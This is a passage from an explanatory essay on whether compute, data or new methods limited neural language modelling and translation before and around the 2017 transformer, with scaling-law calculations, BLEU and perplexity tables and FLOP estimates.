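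| Model | Perplexity after about 10 billion words | Perplexity after about 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 67.1 | 45.3 |
| LSTM, 8.4M weights | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| 65,536 experts | 38.2 | 28.9 |

The mixture-of-experts layers lowered perplexity by 30 per cent after training on 10 billion words and by 39 per cent after 100 billion. The benefit grew with the amount of training data, so a researcher with a small corpus would have underestimated it.

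The table also shows that, surprisingly, the 5-gram model overtook the LSTM. The 5-gram model had a slight advantage because its training text was 30 per cent larger, but the LSTM was too small to make use of so much data. Williams and colleagues had predicted that recurrent networks would beat 5-grams with any amount of text. They estimated that a 5-gram model could never get below a perplexity of about 73 on their own test, which used transcripts of talks, while a network with 8,192 units had already reached 57.5. But they also found that a network with 2,048 units stopped benefiting beyond four billion words, and they recommended making the network larger. Their prediction therefore depends on having enough compute to keep enlarging the network. In the 1990s, more text without more compute would have helped counting models more than neural ones.

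More training time alone did not help much either. When Shazeer and colleagues trained their English-to-French translation model for six days instead of three, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 40.56. Google's 2016 system, which used two and a half times as much arithmetic per word as their model, had scored 39.22 before a final stage of tuning.

### Power laws for recurrent networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured these relationships systematically at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on subsets of a corpus, each roughly twice as large as the last, and searched for the best network size for each subset. The error of the best network followed a power law,

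ε(m) = α mᵝ,

where m is the amount of training data and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Since β is negative, the error falls as the data grows. For LSTMs that predicted words, β was about −0.066. For an LSTM translation model with attention it was about −0.128, but there ε was the share of words the model predicted wrongly, not the loss.

To cut ε by 10 per cent, the data must grow by a factor k such that kᵝ = 0.9, so k = 0.9^(1/β). For the language models,

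k = 0.9^(−1/0.066) ≈ 4.9,

and for translation k ≈ 2.3. Halving the loss of a language model would take 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000 times the data.

Compute has to grow faster than the data, because the best model size grows too. For the language models, that size rose as the data to the power 0.69, so 4.9 times the text needed a network about three times as large. With the same number of passes over the text, cutting the loss by 10 per cent therefore took about 15 times the training compute. At that rate, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 9 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that Kaplan and colleagues later found for transformers.

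Hestness and colleagues also tried recurrent highway networks, whose internal structure is quite different from that of LSTMs, and found a curve with nearly the same exponent. A better optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, lowered the loss of their character models by about 5 per cent at every data size, roughly as much as having 1.7 times the data would. If all innovations worked like that, they would be equally useful at every scale, and researchers could find them on small machines. Hestness and colleagues drew this conclusion and recommended testing new architectures on small data sets. But they tested few architectures, and the mixture of experts seems to be a counterexample. It is not a strict one, because Shazeer and colleagues did not search for the best LSTM size at each amount of data.

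The word models were trained on about 0.8 million to 330 million words. Across that 400-fold range, more data and larger networks steadily improved results, and the law held even for the smallest corpora. This is good evidence that recurrent language models were limited by compute in the 2010s.

It is weaker evidence about what would have happened at much larger scales. The range is equivalent to fewer than four successive cuts of 10 per cent. Google's two trillion words were another 6,000 times larger, and nobody had trained a suitably large LSTM on so much text. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss must level off somewhere, and a curve that was about to flatten could have looked the same over this range. The largest networks also tended to do worse than the law predicted until the researchers retuned their training settings. Some runs lasted six weeks, and many of the largest networks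 ran out of GPU memory. Later researchers fitted LSTMs over a wider range.

### Was parallel text the tighter limit?

The best data on this come from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017). Koehn and Knowles trained three kinds of English-to-Spanish system on eleven amounts of parallel text, from 1/1024 of their corpus to all of it. The three were a phrase-based statistical system, the same system with an added language model trained on two billion words, and an encoder-decoder with attention. Selected BLEU scores follow.

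| English words in the parallel text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 million | 22.2 | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. It overtook the phrase-based system with the large language model somewhere between 96 and 193 million words.

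The neural system was useless when trained on the least data. Given a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election, it produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. When trained on 12 million words, it translated the headline correctly. A group that could train on only a few thousand sentence pairs, as in 1997, would have seen no sign of this improvement in its results on real text. Hestness and colleagues call the part of a learning curve with too little data the small data region, and their advice to test architectures on little data does not apply there.

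Koehn's view that the models of 1997 lacked data fits these curves, but a few language pairs had enough parallel text for a good neural translator long before anyone built one. By 1993, IBM's group had 20 to 30 million words of French-English text, assuming 20 to 25 words per sentence, which is more than the first crossover point. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ISI Arabic-English Automatically Extracted Parallel Text* (2007) contains 1.1 million sentence pairs, with about 31 million English words, extracted by a program from ordinary news archives.

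That text would have been enough only with the methods of 2017. Koehn and Knowles's network had attention and split rare words into pieces, and a network without these features would probably have needed more data, though they mostly kept the default settings, and a network tuned for small corpora might have needed less. A system that merely beat plain phrase-based translation would not have beaten Google's, which had a language model trained on trillions of words. The second crossover is the relevant one for that comparison, and the French-English training text that Sutskever and colleagues used in 2014, with 304 million English words, was well past it.

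Schwenk worked around the shortage of parallel text by re-ranking a statistical system's output with a neural language model. Williams and colleagues used much the same method for English-to-Russian translation, with a network of 3,520 units, and raised BLEU from 32.34 to 33.45. This required a GPU but no additional sentence pairs.

For the largest language pairs, compute and methods therefore seem to have limited progress more than data did until at least the mid-2000s. After that, the supply of parallel text may have determined how soon neural systems could outperform statistical ones. For most other languages, the first limit was data. Google's statistical service started in 2006 with only Arabic and English, and Saphra and colleagues point out that machine translation is still impossible for the vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

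## Experiments of the period that added a new method

Other experiments of the period changed the method but used roughly the same hardware. Several of the papers report training time as well as scores, which gives an idea of how much a method improved results for a given amount of compute. Most of these methods each removed one specific obstacle.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

When a recurrent network makes a wrong prediction, the training program has to work out how much each earlier state contributed to the error. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the influence of a state xₖ on a later state xₜ as a product with one factor for each step between them:

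∂xₜ/∂xₖ = ∏ᵢ Wᵀ diag(σ′(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from k + 1 to t,

where W is the table of recurrent weights and σ′ is the slope of the network's non-linear function. With only one unit, each factor is a single number, w × σ′. The slope of the sigmoid, a common choice of function, never exceeds 1/4, so if w = 2 each factor is at most 0.5. Over 20 words the product is then at most 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth. The other common choice, tanh, has a slope of up to 1. If w = 1.1 and the slope stays near 1, the product over 100 words is about 14,000, and the gradient explodes.

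Extra compute does little to fix vanishing gradients. Each update adds up the gradient contributions from inputs at all distances, and a contribution a million times smaller than the rest has almost no effect, however many updates there are.

The gates of an LSTM change the factors. The network updates its context by the rule cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where fₜ is the forget gate and iₜgₜ is the new information that the network lets in. Along this path each factor is simply fₜ. If the network holds the gate at 0.99, the product over 100 words is still 0.37. (Errors also travel back through the gates themselves, which this calculation leaves out.)

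Gates don't prevent exploding gradients, and the usual remedy is gradient clipping. If the length of the gradient g exceeds a threshold τ, the program replaces g with τg/‖g‖, which has the same direction but length τ. According to Pascanu and colleagues, this crude rule works because the error surface tends to have a steep wall where gradients explode. An ordinary step from the wall moves the weights far from the region they had reached, while a clipped step keeps them nearby, so training can continue. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with about 930,000 words of training text, clipping reduced errors on both training and test text. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) concludes that clipping helped networks learn and did not merely prevent overfitting.

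Vanishing gradients were a harder problem than exploding gradients. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explains that a very large gradient is easy to detect, but a gradient near zero may mean either that the network has missed a dependency or that the text contains none.

In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) measured how much gates helped an English-to-German encoder-decoder with attention. Replacing the decoder's gated units with simple ones lowered BLEU from 21.8 to 15.4, although it removed only 5 per cent of the parameters. The researchers had expected little difference, because attention already gives the decoder direct access to the source sentence. Gates seem to have mattered less in the language models that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained on a billion words, where removing them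 raised perplexity by about five points. That corpus consists of shuffled single sentences, so those models had less context to retain.

An LSTM layer needs four times as much arithmetic as a simple recurrent layer with the same number of units. But the output layer was the bottleneck in Britz and colleagues' network, as in many others of the time.

### The cost of the output layer

To turn its state into probabilities, a network scores every word in the vocabulary and divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With d hidden units and V words in the vocabulary, this takes about d × V multiplications per word of text. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) used a small language model with d = 100, V = 10,000 and a context window of two words. Its output layer needed a million multiplications per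 word, compared with 20,000 for the rest of the network.

Researchers had been trying for years to avoid scoring every word in the vocabulary. In 2005 Morin and Bengio arranged the vocabulary as a tree with words at its leaves, a method now called hierarchical softmax. With a balanced binary tree of 10,000 words, the model can compute a word's probability from about 14 two-way choices instead of 10,000 scores. But the quality of the model depends heavily on the tree, and good trees are hard to find. In 2003 Bengio and Senécal had proposed estimating the sum of the scores from a random sample of words, but when Mnih and Teh tried this, training diverged in nearly every run.

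Their own solution was noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the network to tell the real next word from k random ones. If the model gives a word the probability P(w), and the random draw gives it Pₙ(w), then the probability that the word is real is

P(w) / (P(w) + k Pₙ(w)).

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.02, its overall frequency is 0.001 and k is 25. The formula gives 0.02/0.045, or 0.44. Training raises this value for the real word and lowers it for the 25 random ones, so each update needs scores for only 26 words. Calculating P(w) exactly would require dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary, but Mnih and Teh set that sum to 1 without making the results worse.

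With the full output layer, their model took 21 hours to train and reached a perplexity of 163.5. With 25 random words it took 1.5 hours and reached 163.1. Measured in training time, the compute-equivalent gain was therefore 14. They had predicted more from the formula

speed-up = (cd + V) / (cd + k),

where c is the number of words in the window. For their model this is 10,200/225, or about 45. The new method needed about twice as many passes through the text, though, and their program for it was less optimised.

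The formula also predicts a smaller speed-up for larger networks, falling from 45-fold with 100 hidden units to 6-fold with 1,000. Small networks with large vocabularies, which were all that most researchers could train in the early 2000s, would have benefited most. If the 14-fold saving had applied to the 2003 language model of Bengio's group, training it on 40 processors would have taken a day and a half instead of three weeks.

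The saving applied only to training. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) points out that, in use, the program must still score the whole vocabulary to get valid probabilities, and recommends combining the method with word classes, a two-level version of the tree. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) reports that the method cut training time by a factor of seven and lowered BLEU by 0.2.

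Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, used sampling to enlarge the vocabulary rather than to shorten training. They divided the training text into portions with a limited number of distinct target words, such as 30,000, and scored only those words while training on each portion. Over the whole text, the network learned 500,000 words with about as much computation as the smaller vocabulary required. BLEU rose from 30.0 to 32.7 for English to French and from 16.5 to 17.0 for English to German. Filling in unknown words from a dictionary was a simpler way to get much of the same benefit. When both systems did this, the larger vocabulary's advantage fell to one point for French and vanished for German.

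Translation models could skip most of the computation in the output layer, because the source sentence rules out most words. *Vocabulary Selection Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports an earlier finding that models could use about 1 per cent of the vocabulary, chosen separately for each sentence, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### The fixed-length sentence vector

The early encoder-decoders had to squeeze every source sentence, short or long, into a list of numbers of the same length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why they failed on long sentences. Their network keeps the encoder's state hⱼ for every source position j. Before producing target word i, it compares the decoder's previous state sᵢ₋₁ with each of them and computes a score

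eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ),

where v, W and U are learned weights. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), and cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.

If a three-word sentence has scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first word gets 79 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest. The decoder computes a new average cᵢ to choose each word. Because every step is differentiable, the network learns to assign these weights from sentence pairs alone. Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism for handwriting in 2013, but its focus could only move forwards, which is a severe restriction when translating between languages with different word orders.

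Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same English-to-French text and the same type of GPU. The table shows the networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

| System | GPU hours | Passes through the text | BLEU | BLEU on sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 108 | 4.5 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| With attention | 111 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 34.2 |
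| With attention, trained longer | 252 | 5.0 | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Phrase-based statistical system | – | – | 33.3 | 35.6 |

With the same GPU time, attention added nine BLEU points, even though the network with attention was slower and processed only half as much text in training. More than doubling that network's training time added another 1.7 points. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of attention, because the network with attention also had a second encoder that read the sentence backwards.

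Sentence length accounts for much of the difference. The score of the network without attention dropped sharply as sentences grew longer, while the network with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more. When trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a network with attention scored 21.5, beating the one without attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50. In one test sentence, a doctor has the right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the first half correctly, but then replaced his status as a health care worker with his state of health.

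Britz and colleagues later repeated the comparison for English to German, with four runs of each version. The best network with attention scored 22.5 on average, and the two versions without it scored 11.6 and 10.0. They did not retune the other settings for the versions without attention, which may exaggerate the gap. They also noticed that attention produced much larger gradient updates to the decoder's states, and suggested that it might work mainly as a shortcut for the error signal rather than as a memory. If so, attention and gates partly solved the same problem.

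Extra compute could partly substitute for attention. On the same French test, a single network trained by Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 without attention, higher than the best network in the table, but it used about 80 GPU-days compared with 10.5. Part of its lead probably came from its larger vocabulary, which left it with fewer unknown words.

In the network with attention, about 12 million weights processed each English word and 30 million each French one. Its 111-hour run therefore took

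6 × (12M × 304M + 30M × 348M) × 2.2 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

roughly a tenth of the compute that Sutskever and colleagues used for one network.

### Rare words

The network with attention had already outperformed the phrase-based system on sentences without unknown words. A large part of its remaining problem was limited vocabulary. Networks of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 80,000 words, which is particularly restrictive for German, where writers can freely form new compounds.

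*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) split rare words into pieces using an adapted version of byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm Philip Gage published in 1994. The adapted version starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it first learns to merge "r" with the end-of-word marker, then "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", and then "e" with the final "r". It can then split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

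Byte pair encoding reduced the German training text from 1.75 million distinct words to 63,000 distinct pieces and made it only 12 per cent longer. Splitting it into characters would have made it 5.5 times as long. Sennrich and colleagues compared networks of the same hidden size, each trained for about a week. The baseline used the large-vocabulary method of Jean and colleagues with a dictionary for unknown words. When they combined eight models of each kind, byte pair encoding raised BLEU from 22.8 to 24.1 for English to Russian and from 24.2 to 24.7 for English to German. A simpler scheme, which split rare words into pairs of characters, scored higher for English to German, at 25.3.

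These gains are small compared with the effect of attention, and single models of the same kind could differ by up to one BLEU point. But rare and unseen words made up only about a tenth of the test text. On German words outside the 50,000 most frequent, the accuracy score rose from 36.8 to 41.8 per cent.

The algorithm only counts pairs of symbols, so a 1994 computer could have run it. Phrase-based systems had less reason to split words so finely, because a large vocabulary did not slow them down in the same way. For neural networks, a smaller vocabulary also reduced the computation in the output layer.

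### Overfitting and tuning

A large network trained on a small corpus can memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Dropout counters this by switching off random units during training, but early attempts to use it in recurrent networks worked badly. If dropout erased a unit's memory with a probability of one half at every word, the memory would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten words. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) applied dropout only to the connections between layers, not to those that carry the state from one word to the next.

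Zaremba and colleagues reduced perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 114.5 to 78.4 with dropout, but the networks they compared also differed in size. The one without dropout had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted, while the best one with dropout had 1,500 and took about ten times as long to train. They also reported results from averaging the predictions of several small networks without dropout, which allows a fairer comparison. The GPU time for each group of networks can be calculated from the time for one.

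| Language model | GPU time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One small network, no dropout | 2–3 hours | 114.5 |
| Five small networks, no dropout | 10–15 hours | 84.1 |
| One medium network with dropout | about 12 hours | 82.7 |
| Ten small networks, no dropout | 20–30 hours | 80.0 |
| One large network with dropout | about 24 hours | 78.4 |

Dropout improved perplexity by less than two points at similar GPU time. It was still more convenient, since running one network takes less compute than running ten. Its value also depended on the task. In a translation network with four layers of 1,000 units, dropout raised BLEU from 25.9 to 29.0 without changing the network's size.

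The LSTM could perform much better on the Penn Treebank than earlier results had shown. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used a program to search for the best training settings for the LSTM and two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network and a cell that an automated search had selected from thousands of candidates. With 24 million parameters each, the tuned LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, the highway network 62.2 and the automatically designed cell 59.7. The best published results for the two newer designs had been 65.4 and 62.4, respectively. On Wikitext-2, a corpus about twice as large, the LSTM's lead was larger. On a larger character-level corpus the three were nearly equal, and limited training time kept all of them slightly behind the best published score.

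So some of the apparent progress in recurrent designs between 2014 and 2017 came from uneven tuning, but other improvements were real. The large LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues also had 24 million parameters, and its perplexity was 20 points higher. Much of the difference came from two changes that needed little extra compute. One was a dropout method from *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), which switches off the same units at every time step and so can also be applied to the recurrent connections. The other was to use a single table of word vectors for both input and output. When Melis and colleagues removed either change from their best network, perplexity rose by five or six points. With both, an LSTM of 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 59.6.

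Finding the right settings for one model took about 1,500 training runs. If each run had taken a day on one GPU, as training the large network of Zaremba and colleagues did, the search would have used about four GPU-years. But once someone has published the settings, everyone else can use them with a single run.

### Pretraining on unlabelled text

A classifier needs examples that people have labelled, but a language model can learn from any text. *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015) first trained an LSTM on plain text, then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. The LSTM was trained either to predict the next word or to reproduce a whole document after reading it.

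An LSTM with random initial weights misclassified 13.5 per cent of film reviews from the website IMDB. Starting from the language model's weights lowered the error to 7.6 per cent (the paper also gives 9.0), and starting from those of the network that reproduced documents lowered it to 7.2, compared with a previous best of 7.4. Pretraining also made the network much easier to train, and the number of units and the number of steps over which errors were passed back hardly mattered. Without pretraining, increasing either made training explode, even with carefully tuned gradient clipping.

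More unlabelled text helped further. On a set of about 10,000 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining on the task's own text did not lower the error of 20.3 per cent. Adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to the pretraining text lowered it to 16.7 per cent. The comparison did not hold compute equal, because pretraining took about 500,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, pushed this much further. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text. A single pass took a month on four GPUs. The network had about 82 million parameters, so training took

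6 × 82M × 38 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

nearly ten times as much as one network of Sutskever and colleagues in 2014. A simple classifier that used the network's state then identified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. It matched some older systems with as few as a dozen labelled examples. One of the 4,096 units had come to track sentiment almost on its own.

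But the network did not work equally well on all text. It did poorly at judging whether two sentences about pictures had similar meanings, and a classifier based on word sequences slightly outperformed it on a large set of business reviews. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the narrow training text. They also said that searching for the best design on so much text took a lot of computation, so they had compared candidates at a smaller scale.

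Pretraining could also ease the shortage of parallel text by letting a translation network learn from untranslated text as well as sentence pairs. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) trains one language model on the source language and another on the target language, then uses their weights to initialise the network's encoder and decoder.

### How the methods changed the need for compute

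Tree-structured output layers, noise-contrastive estimation and sampling mainly saved compute. Mnih and Teh cut training from 21 hours to 1.5 and reached the same perplexity as before, which a machine 14 times faster would also have done with the old method. Such savings support both the compute-limited and the ideas-limited view, because compute was the obstacle and a better algorithm removed it on the same machine. The training compute of landmark models grew about 1.8-fold a year between 2003 and 2014, so a 14-fold saving was equivalent to about four and a half years of that growth.

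Dropout and pretraining helped mainly by making added compute useful. Without dropout, a larger network on the Penn Treebank was no better than a small one, so a faster computer would have been useful only for training more small networks. With dropout but no extra compute, the gain was modest. Connections that skip over layers played a similar role in deep networks. Britz and colleagues got a BLEU score of 1.4 from an eight-layer decoder without them and 21.0 with them. There is no good way to divide such a gain between the method and the compute, since neither produces it alone.

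Gates, gradient clipping, attention and subword units needed little extra compute to use. They are better evidence that progress was limited by ideas, because the first three brought large improvements on the same machines and subword units brought a smaller but useful one. Subword units also saved compute, so the categories overlap.

### Did ideas need compute too?

Discovering a method may take a lot of compute even if using it takes little. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) listed the compute needed for training among the main weaknesses of neural translation, because it slowed "the rate of experimental turnaround time and innovation". Britz and colleagues likewise wrote that researchers kept to established designs because wide searches took too much compute. Their study of several hundred runs took more than 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 years on one GPU.

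The networks that Bahdanau and colleagues reported took at most 700 GPU-hours in total, less than a three-hundredth of that figure, so the figure is a poor guide to the compute needed to find the important methods. The 700 hours do leave out failed attempts and preliminary work. The large study confirmed the value of attention and gates, but most of its other findings were about small differences. Word embeddings with 2,048 dimensions scored only 0.4 BLEU higher than those with 128, and LSTMs beat a simpler gated unit by the same amount.

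Small differences between methods take much more compute to detect because the number of runs needed to tell two methods apart grows with (σ/δ)², where σ is the random variation between runs and δ is the true difference. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. Attention added about 11 points of BLEU in a setting where repeated runs varied by about 0.3, so one run of each version would have been enough. Melis and colleagues likewise note that effects in the early years of neural language models were large enough to show up even in careless comparisons. By 2017 the remaining differences were small, so they needed "a huge amount of computation" to measure them.

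Even then, a small laboratory could find improvements. *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation* (Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of making recurrent translators deeper, using a machine with one GPU. The best design was new and gained 1.5 BLEU on average over a strong shallow network. Britz and colleagues had found little benefit from depth with a far larger budget.

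The argument that ideas need compute is stronger for earlier decades. The 111-hour attention run took about 50 times as much compute as the 2003 language model of Bengio's group, and would have lasted nearly three years on the 40 processors used for that model. Researchers could have tried attention on a smaller problem, but the results might not have shown that they needed it. In 1997, the best network of Castaño and colleagues already translated 98 per cent of its artificial sentences correctly, which left almost nothing for attention to improve. The weakness of the fixed-length vector became obvious only when researchers trained encoder-decoders on long sentences from real text.

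The late adoption of gradient clipping is harder to explain by a lack of compute. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described exploding gradients in 1994, and the problem appears even in networks with a single unit. Clipping takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time, but researchers began using it in recurrent language models only around 2010.

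## The transformer against recurrent networks in 2017 and 2018

The transformer dropped recurrence and scored higher than the best earlier translation systems after less training. It could have saved training time by needing less arithmetic for the same quality, or by doing more useful arithmetic per hour on the same chips.

### Why recurrent networks leave GPUs idle

A GPU is fast because its many processors work at the same time, which requires many calculations whose inputs are ready. In a recurrent network, the state after the tenth word depends on the state after the ninth, so a layer has to finish one word before it can start the next. Programs compensate by processing many sentences at once, but GPU memory limits how many.

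*Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs* (Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2016) describes an LSTM with 512 units that reads 64 sentences at a time. The main multiplication for each word splits into 16 blocks, but the GPU, an NVIDIA M40, had 24 processors, so at least a third of the chip was idle. The GPU lost more time starting many small operations and moving their results in and out of memory. A straightforward program reached about 0.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than 10 per cent of the chip's peak of 5.8 × 10¹².

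Much of this waste was avoidable. Appleyard and colleagues merged small operations and ran independent ones at the same time. For example, the GPU can process the ninth word in the second layer while it processes the tenth in the first. These changes cut the time for each word in each layer from 777 microseconds to 70. That works out to about two thirds of the GPU's peak rate, though only for making predictions, not for learning from the errors. NVIDIA built the changes into version 5 of its neural network library.

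The problem persisted. *TBD* (2018), a benchmark study, measured how much of the time a GPU was busy during training. With large batches, most networks kept it busy about 95 per cent of the time or more, but LSTM translation models used it poorly even with the largest batches that fitted into memory. The transformer did not have this problem, so the cause was the LSTM layers and not the task of translation.

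### How self-attention removes the wait

Self-attention is attention within a single text. Each position has a query, a key and a value, as in the 1991 fast-weight network, and takes a weighted average of the values at all positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, stack the queries, keys and values of the whole text into tables Q, K and V and compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

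where d is the length of each key, and softmax takes exponentials and divides them by their sum. All three tables come from the layer below, so no position waits for its neighbour, and the GPU can process the whole text in a few large multiplications.

The decoder must not use the words it is supposed to predict, so the program sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. During training the correct translation is known, so the network can predict all its words at once. The finished model still has to translate new text one word at a time.

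Vaswani and colleagues compare how the cost of a layer grows with the number of words n and the number of units d:

| Layer | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |

For a 50-word sentence and 512 units, a self-attention layer needs about a tenth of the operations of a recurrent layer. It also connects any two words directly, so the error signal no longer has to pass through every word in between.

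But the comparison leaves out most of the arithmetic in a transformer. Each encoder layer also computes the queries, keys and values, combines the results and passes every word through a small feed-forward network. These steps take about 12d² multiplications per word, compared with about 8d² for an LSTM layer of the same width. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds less than 2 per cent at this length, so a whole transformer layer needs about one and a half times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer. If the transformer needed less compute overall, it must have learned more from each operation.

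The benefit of parallel training also depends on the hardware. A processor that performs only a few operations at a time loses little by processing words in order, so self-attention would have had almost no speed advantage on a 1990s workstation.

Researchers have since found a way to train recurrent networks in parallel too. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the steps of a recurrent network as one system of equations and solves it by Newton's method, which improves an approximate solution over several rounds. Adapted LSTMs of 7 billion parameters trained this way reached perplexities comparable to those of similar-sized transformers. Progress was therefore delayed partly by the lack of a method for training recurrent networks in parallel, although this method is useful only on highly parallel chips.

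### The training costs in the 2017 paper

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base transformer with 65 million parameters for 12 hours and a big one with 213 million for three and a half days, both on eight P100 GPUs. They compared both models with earlier systems on two standard test sets. In the table below, GNMT is Google's recurrent system from 2016, and ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which processes words in overlapping windows. The mixture of experts is the one by Shazeer and colleagues. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks.

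| System | BLEU, English to German | FLOP | BLEU, English to French | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
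| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

For German, the base transformer outscored every earlier system. It used 3 to 7 times less compute than the single networks and 23 to 55 times less than the ensembles. For French, only the big transformer came out ahead, with 5 to 7 times less compute than the single networks and about 50 times less than the ensembles. (The French score is uncertain. The running text of the paper gives it as 41.0, which would put the big transformer slightly below both ensembles.)

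These FLOP figures come from the hardware rule, not from counting operations. Vaswani and colleagues assumed a rate for each type of chip, such as 2.8 × 10¹² operations per second for the K80 and 9.5 × 10¹² for the P100. These rates are close to the chips' limits, and the 6.0 × 10¹² they assumed for the M40 is slightly more than the peak given by Appleyard and colleagues. The figures therefore measure chip time, including time when the chips were idle.

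The operations of the transformer itself are easy to count. Each update used about 25,000 source and 25,000 target word pieces, and each weight processes either the source or the target. For the big transformer's 300,000 updates, this gives

6 × 213M × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or 42 per cent of the published figure. The same count for the base transformer gives 9.8 × 10¹⁷, or 30 per cent. Recurrent systems probably used their GPUs less well, so their published figures are further above their true operation counts. The table is therefore a fair guide to savings in GPU time but probably exaggerates the savings in arithmetic.

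### From no gain to more than 300-fold

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano was debating with Eliezer Yudkowsky how abruptly AI might improve. Christiano read the 2017 results as a gain of about 100-fold for German and 10-fold for French. A reader then redid the calculation and got anything from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the method. Comparisons with GNMT alone are enough to produce that whole range:

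| Comparison | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Big transformer and single GNMT | 1.0 | 6 |
| Base transformer and single GNMT | 7 | 42 |
| Big transformer and GNMT ensemble | 8 | 48 |
| Base transformer and GNMT ensemble | 55 | 333 |
| BLEU gained per extra FLOP | 5 | 145 |

Using the GNMT ensemble as the baseline multiplies the ratio by about eight, because the ensemble took eight times the compute of a single network. It gained only 1.7 BLEU for German and 1.2 for French, so it was a very inefficient use of compute.

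Using the base transformer instead of the big one multiplies the ratio by seven. The substitution is reasonable for German, where the base transformer scored higher than GNMT. For French it scored three points below the GNMT ensemble, so the ratio of 333 overstates the transformer's advantage. The ratio of 1.0 for German understates it, because the big transformer scored almost four points higher than GNMT with the same compute.

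The last row follows the reader's attempt to allow for diminishing returns. It divides the BLEU gained per extra FLOP in going from the base to the big transformer by the same ratio for going from GNMT to its ensemble. The reader got about 5 for German and 100 to 300 for French, but pointed out that this method compares making a network larger with averaging several networks.

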